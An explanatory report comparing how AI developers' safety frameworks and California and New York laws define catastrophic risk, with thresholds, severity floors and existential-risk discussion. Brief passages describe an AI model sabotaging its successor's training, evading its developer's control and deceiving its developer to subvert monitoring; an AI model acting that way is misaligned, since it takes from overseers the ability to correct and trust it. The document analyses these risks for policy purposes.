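# How AI developers define catastrophic and systemic risk

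## What AI risk frameworks are and how they describe risk

An AI risk framework is a document in which a developer of advanced AI models describes how it identifies, assesses and limits the gravest risks from those models. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. "Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable current models. Many developers also have broader policies for AI risks in general. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, a framework adds a layer of scrutiny for the most severe, large-scale risks. The usual example is a model helping someone build a biological weapon.

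Most frameworks also contain the company's rule for when a model is too dangerous to release without extra protection. That rule depends on how the company defines the harm, and definitions differ between companies.

### Hazard, harm, severity and probability

A pan of hot oil on a kitchen stove is a hazard, meaning a thing or situation that can cause damage. The harm is the damage itself, such as a burned hand or a burned-down house. Severity is how bad the harm would be, and probability is how likely it is within some period, such as a year. Risk combines severity and probability, in the simplest case by multiplying them. Suppose a cook has a 1 in 10 chance each year of a burn that costs $100 to treat, and a 1 in 2,000 chance of a fire that costs $300,000. The expected yearly loss is $10 from burns and $150 from fire, so fire carries fifteen times the risk even though it is much less likely.

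An insurer can estimate those probabilities from past kitchen fires, but AI developers mostly have no comparable record. The Frontier Model Forum notes that nuclear engineers often estimate risk from the historical failure rates of components, whereas estimates for frontier AI are largely qualitative, and any numbers often come from consulting experts. Developers therefore tend to ask whether a credible pathway leads from the model to the harm. They trace such pathways in a threat model, a step-by-step account of how someone might use a model to cause damage, or how the model might cause it unprompted. A credible pathway can still be improbable, but the Forum holds that some risks are potentially catastrophic enough to include anyway. Because probability is left this vague, which risks a framework covers depends largely on how it defines severity.

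### Capability thresholds, safeguards and residual risk

Developers have no record of accidents to rely on, so they tie their precautions to what a model can do. A capability threshold is a described level of ability that triggers extra safeguards. METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, surveyed developers' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The survey reproduces the thresholds of most of the companies that had published frameworks by December 2025. The biology thresholds are the best illustration of how they work.

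Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology and chemistry if the model can give novices meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A novice here is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. A model can reach this level without having harmed anyone, and OpenAI may still release it, but only with safeguards. These might include training the model to refuse certain requests, filters that block dangerous answers, and security against theft of the model's weights, the numerical parameters that would let a thief run a private copy. A persistent user may still find a wording that gets past the filters, or a thief may get the weights. The risk that remains after safeguards is called residual risk, and the decision to release depends on it. OpenAI also has a "Critical" level, for instance for a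 model that can help an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat. At that level, it requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

The Forum describes the same sequence in general terms, with one threshold for the dangerous ability and another for the residual risk a company will accept. Companies use much firmer wording for abilities than for residual risk. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" it, and Microsoft whether they "effectively reduce" potential harms. An outsider could check whether a novice completed a laboratory protocol with a model's help, but would find it much harder to check whether a company has minimised a risk sufficiently.

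The ability thresholds also differ in whom they concern and whether they include severity. The threshold set by G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates, concerns an individual with only introductory biology experience. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version concerns people with low to medium resources, and requires that the model's help add expected harm "at severe scale". OpenAI instead describes the ability in its threshold and defines severe harm separately.

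Risk assessments also depend on the baseline for comparison. OpenAI uses 2021 as its baseline, and Google DeepMind compares the help its model provides with what would be available in a world without generative AI. A developer can instead assess marginal risk, the risk its model adds to what other available models already pose. The Frontier Model Forum describes drawbacks to both fixed and moving baselines without choosing between them. A fixed baseline could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors proceed with weaker safeguards, while a moving one invites "risk creep", in which developers use each new release to justify the next.

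### From voluntary policies to legal duties

METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Anthropic issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, and OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework late that year. Both companies acted voluntarily.

The practice spread after the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed and four joined later. Each promised to publish a framework and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. Signatories could base their thresholds on model capabilities, estimates of risk, existing safeguards or the setting in which people would use the model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a policy research institute, thought this flexibility could bring industry on board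 and perhaps help build an informal international consensus, but not replace regulation. It also allowed companies to keep the same promise while defining intolerable risk quite differently.

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the commitments at the Seoul summit. In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese firms signed a domestic set of AI Safety Commitments, promising to test their models for severe threats and to be open about what the models can and cannot do. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) found the language strikingly similar to that of the Seoul commitments.

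Legislators then made part of this practice mandatory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 1, 2026 (National Law Review, *California’s SB 53*, 2026). It requires large frontier developers to write, follow and publish a framework that includes the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, a term the statute defines. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 contain the same requirement on thresholds. In the European Union, companies that sign the Code of Practice accompanying the AI Act commit to defining measurable tiers of "systemic risk", including at least one that their model has not yet reached. Developers covered by these rules can no longer freely decide what the central terms mean, at least in the documents they write to comply.

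### Who publishes a framework

METR counted twelve publishers of these frameworks in December 2025. Several have since revised their frameworks, and DeepSeek has published one. For OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the table shows the versions in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The *Index*, a graded comparison by a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risk, used evidence up to June 3, 2026.

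| Developer | Document | Version or date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2, April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 2, April 2026 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | August 2025 |
| DeepSeek | Policy on AI systemic risk management | December 2026 |
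| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | public by December 2025 |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | public by December 2025 |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | public by December 2025 |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | public by December 2025 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | public by December 2025 |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | public by December 2025 |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | public by December 2025 |

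A company can appear in this table without having defined a catastrophe. METR looked for nine common elements in the twelve frameworks of 2025. All twelve companies described safeguards on release, some form of accountability and a way of updating the document, and eleven covered the security of model weights. Only nine had capability thresholds; Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA did not. Cohere's framework covers harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, which are serious but can occur without a mass-casualty event.

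Nine of the twelve set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Some of the largest companies have since weakened these conditions. The Future of Life Institute reports that by mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses twelve frameworks, describes commitments so vague that readers can hardly predict a company's decisions or tell whether it has kept its word. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54 percent in that assessment, compared with a median of about 18 percent.

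A list of developers without frameworks is harder to keep current. In December 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six Seoul signatories had still published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu (now Z.ai). IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. A month earlier, the Future of Life Institute had found no public framework for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai. Its 2026 index again found none for those three, and none for Mistral.

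For DeepSeek the finding is now out of date. On December 3, 2026 the company put a policy on systemic risk on its website, as reported in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. The policy concerns cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, nearly the same four risks that signatories of the European Code must always consider. DeepSeek sorts its unreleased models into three tiers by comparing them with other companies' models:

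- An L1 model is weaker in the relevant field than the strongest open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. DeepSeek may release its weights after a safety assessment.
- An L2 model equals or beats the open-weight models but falls short of the frontier. It needs further risk analysis, additional safeguards and the approval of a new ethics committee.
- An L3 model has reached the frontier. Besides the committee's approval, it needs a sufficient margin between its residual risk and the company's red lines before DeepSeek releases its weights.

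This approach sorts models by marginal risk. The reasoning is that a model weaker than those people can already download adds little danger, whatever its absolute capabilities. The boundaries will rise as competitors release stronger models, which could cause the risk creep that worries the Frontier Model Forum. The red lines might act as a fixed limit, but an L1 model can be released without the red-line analysis that the higher tiers require.

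### One company, two definitions

Anthropic and OpenAI now each have two frameworks. SB 53 requires Anthropic to publish a framework, so it wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 and kept its Preparedness Framework. The two new documents are compliance frameworks, which developers write to meet a legal duty, using definitions from the law.

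Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in two senses, so an incident can count as catastrophic in one of its documents and not in another. The risks it must manage under its compliance framework include a single incident with more than fifty deaths. Anthropic notes there that its Responsible Scaling Policy reserves the term for more extreme risks, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". A cyberattack on a hospital network that killed sixty patients would meet the figure in the compliance framework but fall far short of the extremes named in the voluntary policy.

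Only legislators can change the definition in the statute, but Anthropic can revise its voluntary one whenever it chooses. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023, five of them from 2026.

### What a definition has to settle

Any definition of catastrophic risk has to specify how much harm is enough and how it would come about. OpenAI sets its threshold for severe harm at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, while xAI sets its threshold for catastrophic misuse at just over a hundred deaths. METR found that the most common threat models were biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. If a popular chatbot gave slightly wrong medical advice to millions of people, as many people might die as in an attack, but the case would fit none of these threat models.

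Risks also differ in who or what causes the harm. xAI's framework has two main categories: malicious use, where a person intends the damage, and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct the model. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by a largely Chinese group of experts, has a separate category for "social cognition and structural risks". These include harms that no single person or model causes, such as changes in employment and education that build up as millions of people use AI for ordinary purposes.

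Such changes take years, so a definition also needs a time frame for the harm. Meta considers only outcomes that are, among other things, "instantaneous or irremediable". The World Internet Conference judges consequences by their reach, duration and reversibility, and sets no numerical threshold. A decade-long decline in public trust could rank high on those criteria. Under Meta's test, it would count only if it were irreparable, which nobody would know until the decade was over.

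## How large a harm must be to count as catastrophic

Among the large developers, OpenAI and xAI set a severity floor, a number of casualties or amount of financial damage below which a harm does not count as catastrophic. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon describe the harm in words, although Anthropic at first gave figures too.

### Definitions with figures

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published on December 18, 2023, defined catastrophic risk as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or "the severe harm or death of many individuals". The definition included existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential.

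Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 15, 2025) uses a different central term, "severe harm", which a footnote defines as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. The dollar threshold is the same as in the beta, but "many individuals" has become thousands, and the definition no longer mentions existential risk. A nerve-agent attack that killed 300 people would arguably have counted under the beta, but it falls below the new threshold. OpenAI says it set the threshold high so that the gravest risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms.

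OpenAI's floor applies to harm that could happen, so the company can act before thousands of people die. In 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo sect released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway. More than a dozen people died and thousands sought treatment, most without grave injuries, so the toll was far below OpenAI's floor. But the sarin was impure, and the sect's members spread it crudely, by puncturing plastic bags with umbrella tips. A model that supplied the missing skill could contribute to a much deadlier attack. OpenAI would have reason to guard against such help, because it asks whether a plausible threat model would lead to severe harm.

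OpenAI's footnote on severe harm does not set an exact minimum for "thousands" of deaths, or require the deaths to come from a single event or within a set period. By the footnote alone, a fault in medical software that killed ten people a week would count as severe harm, since it would cause more than 5,000 deaths in ten years. OpenAI probably still would not make it one of the areas it tracks most closely, because harm in those areas must also be immediate or have no feasible remedy.

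OpenAI may soon change this definition. In August 2026 it announced it was rewriting the framework, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, it still applied the existing framework to its new model Astra, the first it has rated Critical for cybersecurity.

xAI's floor is much lower. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, a "catastrophic malicious use event" involves more than 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. OpenAI's minimum is at least twenty times higher for deaths and about two hundred times higher for money. The malware NotPetya, which spread from Ukraine to companies around the world in 2017, did more than $10 billion in damage according to a White House assessment. If it counted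 as cyberterrorism, it would be a catastrophe ten times over by xAI's measure, while OpenAI would need to see a loss at least twenty times larger. xAI's dollar figure is the same as the one in California's statute, which has a floor of fifty deaths.

### Definitions in words

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, described catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation that an AI model directly causes. It gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as an example of that scale, not as a strict minimum. OpenAI uses nearly the same figures today.

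The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has no such figures in its definition. A footnote in version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026, applies the term to "the most severe potential harms from advanced AI", with existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems as examples. Anthropic adds that it uses the term in its plain meaning and does not adopt any statutory definition. Thousands of deaths in one city would have matched the 2023 example but would be far less severe than either 2026 example. Anthropic could still include them, because it introduces the 2026 examples with "such as".

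Anthropic's policy gives one concrete measure of scale, in its threshold for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. That threshold concerns weapons that could have consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19, from which governments have reported more than seven million deaths to the World Health Organization. A separate threshold covers models that could help people with basic technical training make existing types of these weapons. It gives no measure of scale and refers only to weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages".

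The definition of catastrophic harm matters more in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* than it did in version 2.2 (2025). Under version 3.4, someone at Anthropic has to judge whether a given weapon could do catastrophic damage before the threshold applies. The comparable threshold in version 2.2's summary table was the ability to help certain people create or obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, however destructive those weapons were.

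The link between the model and the damage has also become looser. In 2023 the model had to cause the devastation directly, but one threshold in version 3.4 concerns AI systems that could carry out sabotage "leading to irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". For instance, a model used inside an AI company might tamper with the training of its successor. The sabotage itself would kill nobody, and the later catastrophe might never happen. Under this threshold, the increase in the odds has to be irreversible. Anthropic does not seem to require permanence elsewhere, since its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, separately analyzes catastrophic harm from reversible and irreversible threats.

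Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 17, 2026) distinguishes "severe" harm from "significant" harm. Its Critical Capability Levels are abilities that could lead to severe harm without safeguards. Its Tracked Capability Levels, new in this version, are for harm that is significant but not severe. Google DeepMind doesn't define "severe" or "significant" or attach a number to either word anywhere in the framework, though the glossary has entries for both kinds of level and for terms as specific as "alert thresholds". In a 2025 announcement of the framework's third version, the company wrote that it addresses risks in proportion to their severity. That requires some way of ranking harms, but readers cannot tell where the line between the two levels lies.

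The biology threshold's reference to expected harm "at severe scale" is also ambiguous, because "severe" could describe either the attack or the expected increase in harm. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. The attack would be severe by OpenAI's measure, so the model would meet the threshold on the first reading. But the expected number of deaths would rise by only ten a year, so on the second reading it might not.

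Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework, since replaced, defined catastrophic outcomes as those with large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects, but gave no figures. OpenAI acknowledges that these criteria influenced its own, to which it added figures. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework (2025) covers risks to national security and "at-scale" risks to public safety, while Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework (2025) covers "severe public safety risks". Neither company gives a figure. Microsoft's inclusion of national security could still matter, because a model that helped a foreign state steal military secrets might endanger national security without immediately endangering the public.

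### The definitions compared

In the table, "none" means that the definition and the criteria attached to it contain no such condition.

| Developer and version | Term | Casualties | Money | Reversibility | Causal link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Catastrophic risk | Thousands of deaths, as an example | Hundreds of billions of dollars, as an example | None | A model directly causes the harm |
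| Anthropic, 3.4, July 2026 | Catastrophic risk | No figure; COVID-19 as yardstick for novel weapons | None | Only for sabotage, which must irreversibly raise the odds of catastrophe | Harm "from advanced AI"; each threshold has its own link |
| OpenAI, beta, December 2023 | Catastrophic risk | "Many individuals" dead or severely harmed | Hundreds of billions of dollars | None | None |
| OpenAI, 2, April 2025 | Severe harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Immediate or irremediable, for tracked areas | A pathway that frontier AI enables, to an outcome not possible with existing tools |
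| Google DeepMind, 3.1, April 2026 | Severe harm, significant harm | None | None | None | For misuse, harm added to a world without generative AI |
| Meta, 2025 | Catastrophic outcome | None | None | Potentially irreversible; immediate or irremediable | A pathway to an outcome not possible with existing tools |
| xAI, August 2025 | Catastrophic malicious use event | More than 100 deaths | More than $1 billion | None | Weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism |
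| Microsoft, 2025 | National security and at-scale public safety risks | None | None | None | A capability of the model adds to the risk |
| Amazon, 2025 | Severe public safety risk | None | None | None | The model gives help beyond public tools |

The British government's 2023 National Risk Register rates the impact of each risk on five levels, the highest of which, "catastrophic", begins above 1,000 deaths. An attack that just passed xAI's threshold would fall in the middle level, which covers 41 to 200 deaths, while the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's definition would fall in the highest. The register covers only one country, however. In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković considered 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage too little for a global catastrophe, and 10 million deaths or $10 trillion enough. OpenAI's severe harm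 can therefore be a disaster on the scale of one country, whereas the COVID-19 yardstick in Anthropic's policy comes close to a global catastrophe in Bostrom and Ćirković's sense.

### Existential risk

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) gave the standard definition of an existential risk, which is one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. He arrived at it by sorting risks according to how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A car theft affects one person and a recession affects a whole country, but the victims of both can recover. A thinning ozone layer affects everyone, but humanity can endure it, whereas an existential risk affects everyone and allows no recovery.

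In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom revised the wording so that the second part concerns the loss of humanity's potential for *desirable* development. The added word matters because a civilisation could survive and become very powerful while remaining permanently bad for the people in it. Besides extinction, he lists outcomes in which humanity stagnates permanently at a low level of technology, reaches a high level with flaws that nobody can repair, or builds a good future and then ruins it.

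A catastrophe can be enormous without being existential. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions of people, by most estimates, but the world's population kept growing afterwards. An existential loss also need not kill anyone. Suppose a small group used AI systems to run the police, armies and courts of every country, and nobody could ever remove it. People might live long and prosperous lives, but they and their descendants would never again choose how to govern themselves. If nobody died and economic output kept rising, this loss would meet neither the casualty threshold nor the economic damage threshold in OpenAI's definition. The same would be true if people lost control of their institutions gradually, without a takeover.

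A floor does not distinguish between the harms above it, so an attack that kills 5,000 people and the extinction of humanity both count as severe harm for OpenAI. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit held that the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors could rebuild civilisation. He thought most people would disagree. With a population of eight billion, the second war would kill 80 million more people than the first, an increase of only about one percent. Raising the floor enough to exclude a 5,000-death attack would still treat both wars alike, and it would also exclude the bloodless takeover.

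A company could reply that it does not need to tell these cases apart if it takes strong precautions against all of them. OpenAI does grade its precautions, but by a model's abilities. Its High level covers abilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and its Critical level covers those that open an unprecedented route. In biology, OpenAI associates the Critical level with millions of deaths. For AI that improves itself, it names the risk that people could lose control of the system. These passages concern outcomes far beyond thousands of deaths, and the second concerns a possible route to existential loss, which OpenAI's definition of severe harm does not mention.

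Google DeepMind does not use the term "existential risk", but one of its thresholds covers models that can automate the work of any of Google's teams improving AI capabilities. The company writes that the result "could be catastrophic" if an attacker obtained such a model and there were no effective defence against rapidly improving and potentially superhuman AI. Among the current definitions, only Anthropic's explicitly mentions existential threats.

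A framework can name existential risk in its definition without protecting against it, as a criticism of OpenAI's beta illustrates. In *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, an early reader welcomed the document's structure but considered its thresholds much too high. The reader wrote that a system might plausibly kill everyone without reaching the Critical level in any category. The beta allowed OpenAI to keep developing a model that it rated High after safeguards, and ruled out further development only at Critical. The reader called this a potentially fatal flaw and asked for counterarguments. Whether or not the worry was right, it concerned the capability thresholds, so including existential risk in a footnote could not have resolved it. Version 2 omits existential risk from its definition, but in it OpenAI undertakes to halt development of a model that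 reaches the Critical level for self-improvement until it has specified adequate safeguards.

### Figures or plain meaning

The best reason for a numerical floor is that people outside the company can use it. If OpenAI's analysts found a plausible way for a model to help kill 3,000 people, the company could hardly claim that the harm was too small for its framework. Anthropic could make that claim because its policy sets no figure, and a critic could appeal only to the ordinary meaning of "catastrophic". A figure also makes a change of standard visible, as when OpenAI went from "many individuals" to thousands. If Anthropic's staff gradually came to require worse harm before calling it catastrophic, the wording of the policy could stay the same.

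Google DeepMind's framework has the same weakness. The company concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary, calls the new version an improvement but objects that the company still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. If the company published a figure for severe harm, outsiders would at least know which question it had to answer, though the company would still make the decision.

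Defenders of definitions without numbers reply that numerical thresholds imply more precision than anyone can achieve. No one has observed a novice carrying out an attack with the help of a frontier model, so an estimate of the death toll might range from 200 to 20,000. OpenAI's threshold falls within that range. Deciding whether the attack counts as catastrophic then requires judgment, just as it would without a number, and the number may make that judgment look like a measurement.

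This objection is partly right, but it applies to the estimate more than to the floor. With a floor such as 2,000 deaths, two analysts who disagree about how many people an attack would kill can state their disagreement usefully. One might see a 10 percent chance that an attack, if it happened, would exceed the floor, and the other a 60 percent chance. If the standard were only the word "catastrophic", they might agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether the harm qualified. The objection does show that the figure settles little by itself. OpenAI requires a "plausible" threat model without saying how probable the harm must be, and it rates models by whether they give a novice "meaningful" help. More cases probably depend on how people interpret those two words than on the number.

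A floor also creates a sharp divide between harms just above and just below it. OpenAI's definition covers an attack expected to kill 3,000 people but not one expected to kill 900, although a sensible person would want precautions against both. OpenAI says that other parts of its safety work deal with harms below the floor. Google DeepMind handles the problem better with its second tier, which brings significant but not severe harms into the framework itself and applies lighter precautions to them. A company could attach figures to both tiers, as the British government does with its five levels.

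The more serious complaint is that deaths and dollars leave out much of what people fear from AI. In the 2023 beta of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI treated persuasion as a category of catastrophic risk, partly because a highly persuasive model could affect elections and "democratic outcomes". OpenAI removed the category in version 2, saying it did not fit the definition of severe harm. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found that reasoning unconvincing and noted that the most extreme level in the beta had described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest. The damage from such a model is hard to express as a number of deaths, and only some of it would show up as economic loss, since a stolen election can leave the economy intact.

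A collapse of confidence in elections across many countries could reasonably count as the destabilisation of global systems, one of the two examples in Anthropic's definition. One of Anthropic's thresholds also concerns automated research that could rapidly disrupt the global balance of power. At that level, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt controls to keep even a company's chief executive from evading the rules on how people may use its models, a recommendation that would be hard to derive from a count of casualties.

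A company can define catastrophic harm broadly and still leave out some of the harms that fit the definition. In the 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic recognised that highly persuasive models might be dangerous but left them out of its commitments, because it did not think the ability was well enough understood. Google DeepMind's wording is equally open, since "severe" harm can include harmful manipulation but does not have to. The company chose to include it, though it calls the threshold exploratory. A company's list of thresholds is therefore a better guide than its definition of catastrophe to whether it guards against damage to elections.

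Numerical thresholds can cover harms other than deaths and financial losses. In its risk register, the British government also rates harms such as disruption to essential services and damage to the environment. A developer could similarly specify how many people would have to lose electricity, and for how long. This approach works for countable damage but works badly for the permanent loss of self-government, where permanence matters more than the number of people affected on any given day.

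The best definition would probably count any harm above a stated number of deaths or amount of damage, as well as irreversible harm to humanity's future whatever the toll. OpenAI's beta framework came close to this, giving a monetary figure and explicitly including existential risk. OpenAI has since kept the monetary figure, made the casualty figure more specific and dropped existential risk from its definition, while Anthropic has dropped its figures and put existential threats at the centre of its definition.

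The two companies' compliance frameworks restore some of the accountability lost when a threshold is described without a number, because outsiders can hold Anthropic to the statutory figure wherever the statute applies. The frameworks do not help with promises that go beyond the law. OpenAI notes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

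## Catastrophic risk in American state law

California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk from AI in almost the same words. The definition first appeared in California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, and the other two states adopted it in laws that take effect on January 1, 2027. It determines which risks a large developer must cover in its published framework, assess before it releases a model, and report to the state if the harm occurs. None of these laws prohibits a company from building a model that poses a catastrophic risk.

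### California's definition, clause by clause

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things listed in the act. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to publish a framework.

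The act does not define "foreseeable" or "material". In ordinary legal usage, a risk is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the developer's position would anticipate it, and material if it is significant enough to affect a decision. Neither word implies a particular probability. A company that puts the yearly chance of an attack killing 60 people at 1 in 10,000 therefore has to decide for itself whether that risk is material, and the state's attorney general might disagree. OpenAI's voluntary framework also does not specify how probable a harm must be.

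The risk can come from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so the definition also covers models that a company has not released. For example, someone might steal the weights from a server, or a model used inside the company might get around the company's controls. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

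A model can "materially contribute" to a harm without being its main cause. If a chemist making a nerve agent cannot purify it and a model solves the problem, the chemist still commits any murders that follow, but the model's contribution is arguably material. Anthropic's 2023 definition required a model to cause the devastation directly, so it would probably not have covered this case.

Deaths and serious injuries count together toward the threshold, so an attack that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody would exceed it. Property can be tangible or intangible, so it probably includes stolen money and destroyed data. A fall in a company's share price does not count. Lost income is harder to classify. If a cyberattack closed a factory for a month, the ruined machines would count as damaged property, but the lost sales might not. OpenAI's definition avoids this problem because it refers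 to economic damage in general.

The harm must also come from an incident in which the model does one of the following:

- It provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, and no human meaningfully oversees, intervenes in or supervises what it does.
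- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The act treats weapons and cyberattacks differently. A model that advises a terrorist on a pathogen fits the definition even if the terrorist directs every step. A model that writes malware for a hacker who then chooses the targets and launches the attack probably does not fit, even if the attack destroys $5 billion of property, because a human supervised the conduct. The word "oversight" could cause disputes about less closely supervised attacks. If a criminal tells a model to rob banks and then leaves it unattended, a court would have to decide whether giving the instruction amounted to meaningful supervision.

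SB 53 excludes some risks that would otherwise qualify, including those from information that people can already find "in a substantially similar form" outside AI models. A recipe from a chemistry textbook is excluded, but a working protocol that a model assembled from two hundred scattered papers probably is not. Availability from other foundation models does not count, so a developer cannot excuse dangerous instructions by pointing out that a competitor's model also gives them. For information, this prevents the risk creep that worries the Frontier Model Forum.

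The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. If the armed forces lawfully used a model in an operation that killed more than fifty people, the developer would not have to treat that as a catastrophic risk. The last exclusion covers harm from a model combined with other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It adds little, since the main clause already requires a material contribution.

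Developers must report some events that are far below the threshold for catastrophic risk. The act's "critical safety incidents" include any loss of control over a frontier model, or theft of its weights, that results in injury to even one person. A model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring can also count, even if no one is injured, if it does so outside a test and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

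### From the bills to the final laws

SB 53 replaced a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to an analysis by California's Assembly Privacy Committee (2025), legislators then narrowed SB 53 to answer its opponents. They dropped a requirement for independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

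An earlier version of the bill defined "dangerous capabilities" separately, and the Assembly Privacy Committee notes that the final text merges that definition into the one for catastrophic risk. Legislators also added the exclusions for public information, share prices and the federal government, and limited some categories of critical safety incident to incidents that actually cause harm. The committee's analysis summarises catastrophic risks as those that would cause "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage", which leaves out injuries and the requirements that the harm come from a single incident and involve the listed conduct. Journalists and companies often shorten the definition in the same way, which makes it sound much broader than it is.

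The change was larger in New York, where the legislature's 2025 version of the RAISE Act used the term "critical harm". The *Guide to the RAISE Act* lists the minimum threshold as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that California's text replaced much of the original.

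The amendment to New York's law halved the casualty threshold, which alone would have covered more events. But it also required the harm to arise from a single incident, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. An attack that kills 70 people therefore meets the threshold only under the amended law, while a hundred deaths in separate incidents could have met it only under the original.

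The amended wording, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, matches California's almost exactly, including the exclusions. The practical differences are in reporting deadlines and fines. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's 15 days, and fines them up to $3 million for a repeated violation, whereas California's limit is $1 million per violation.

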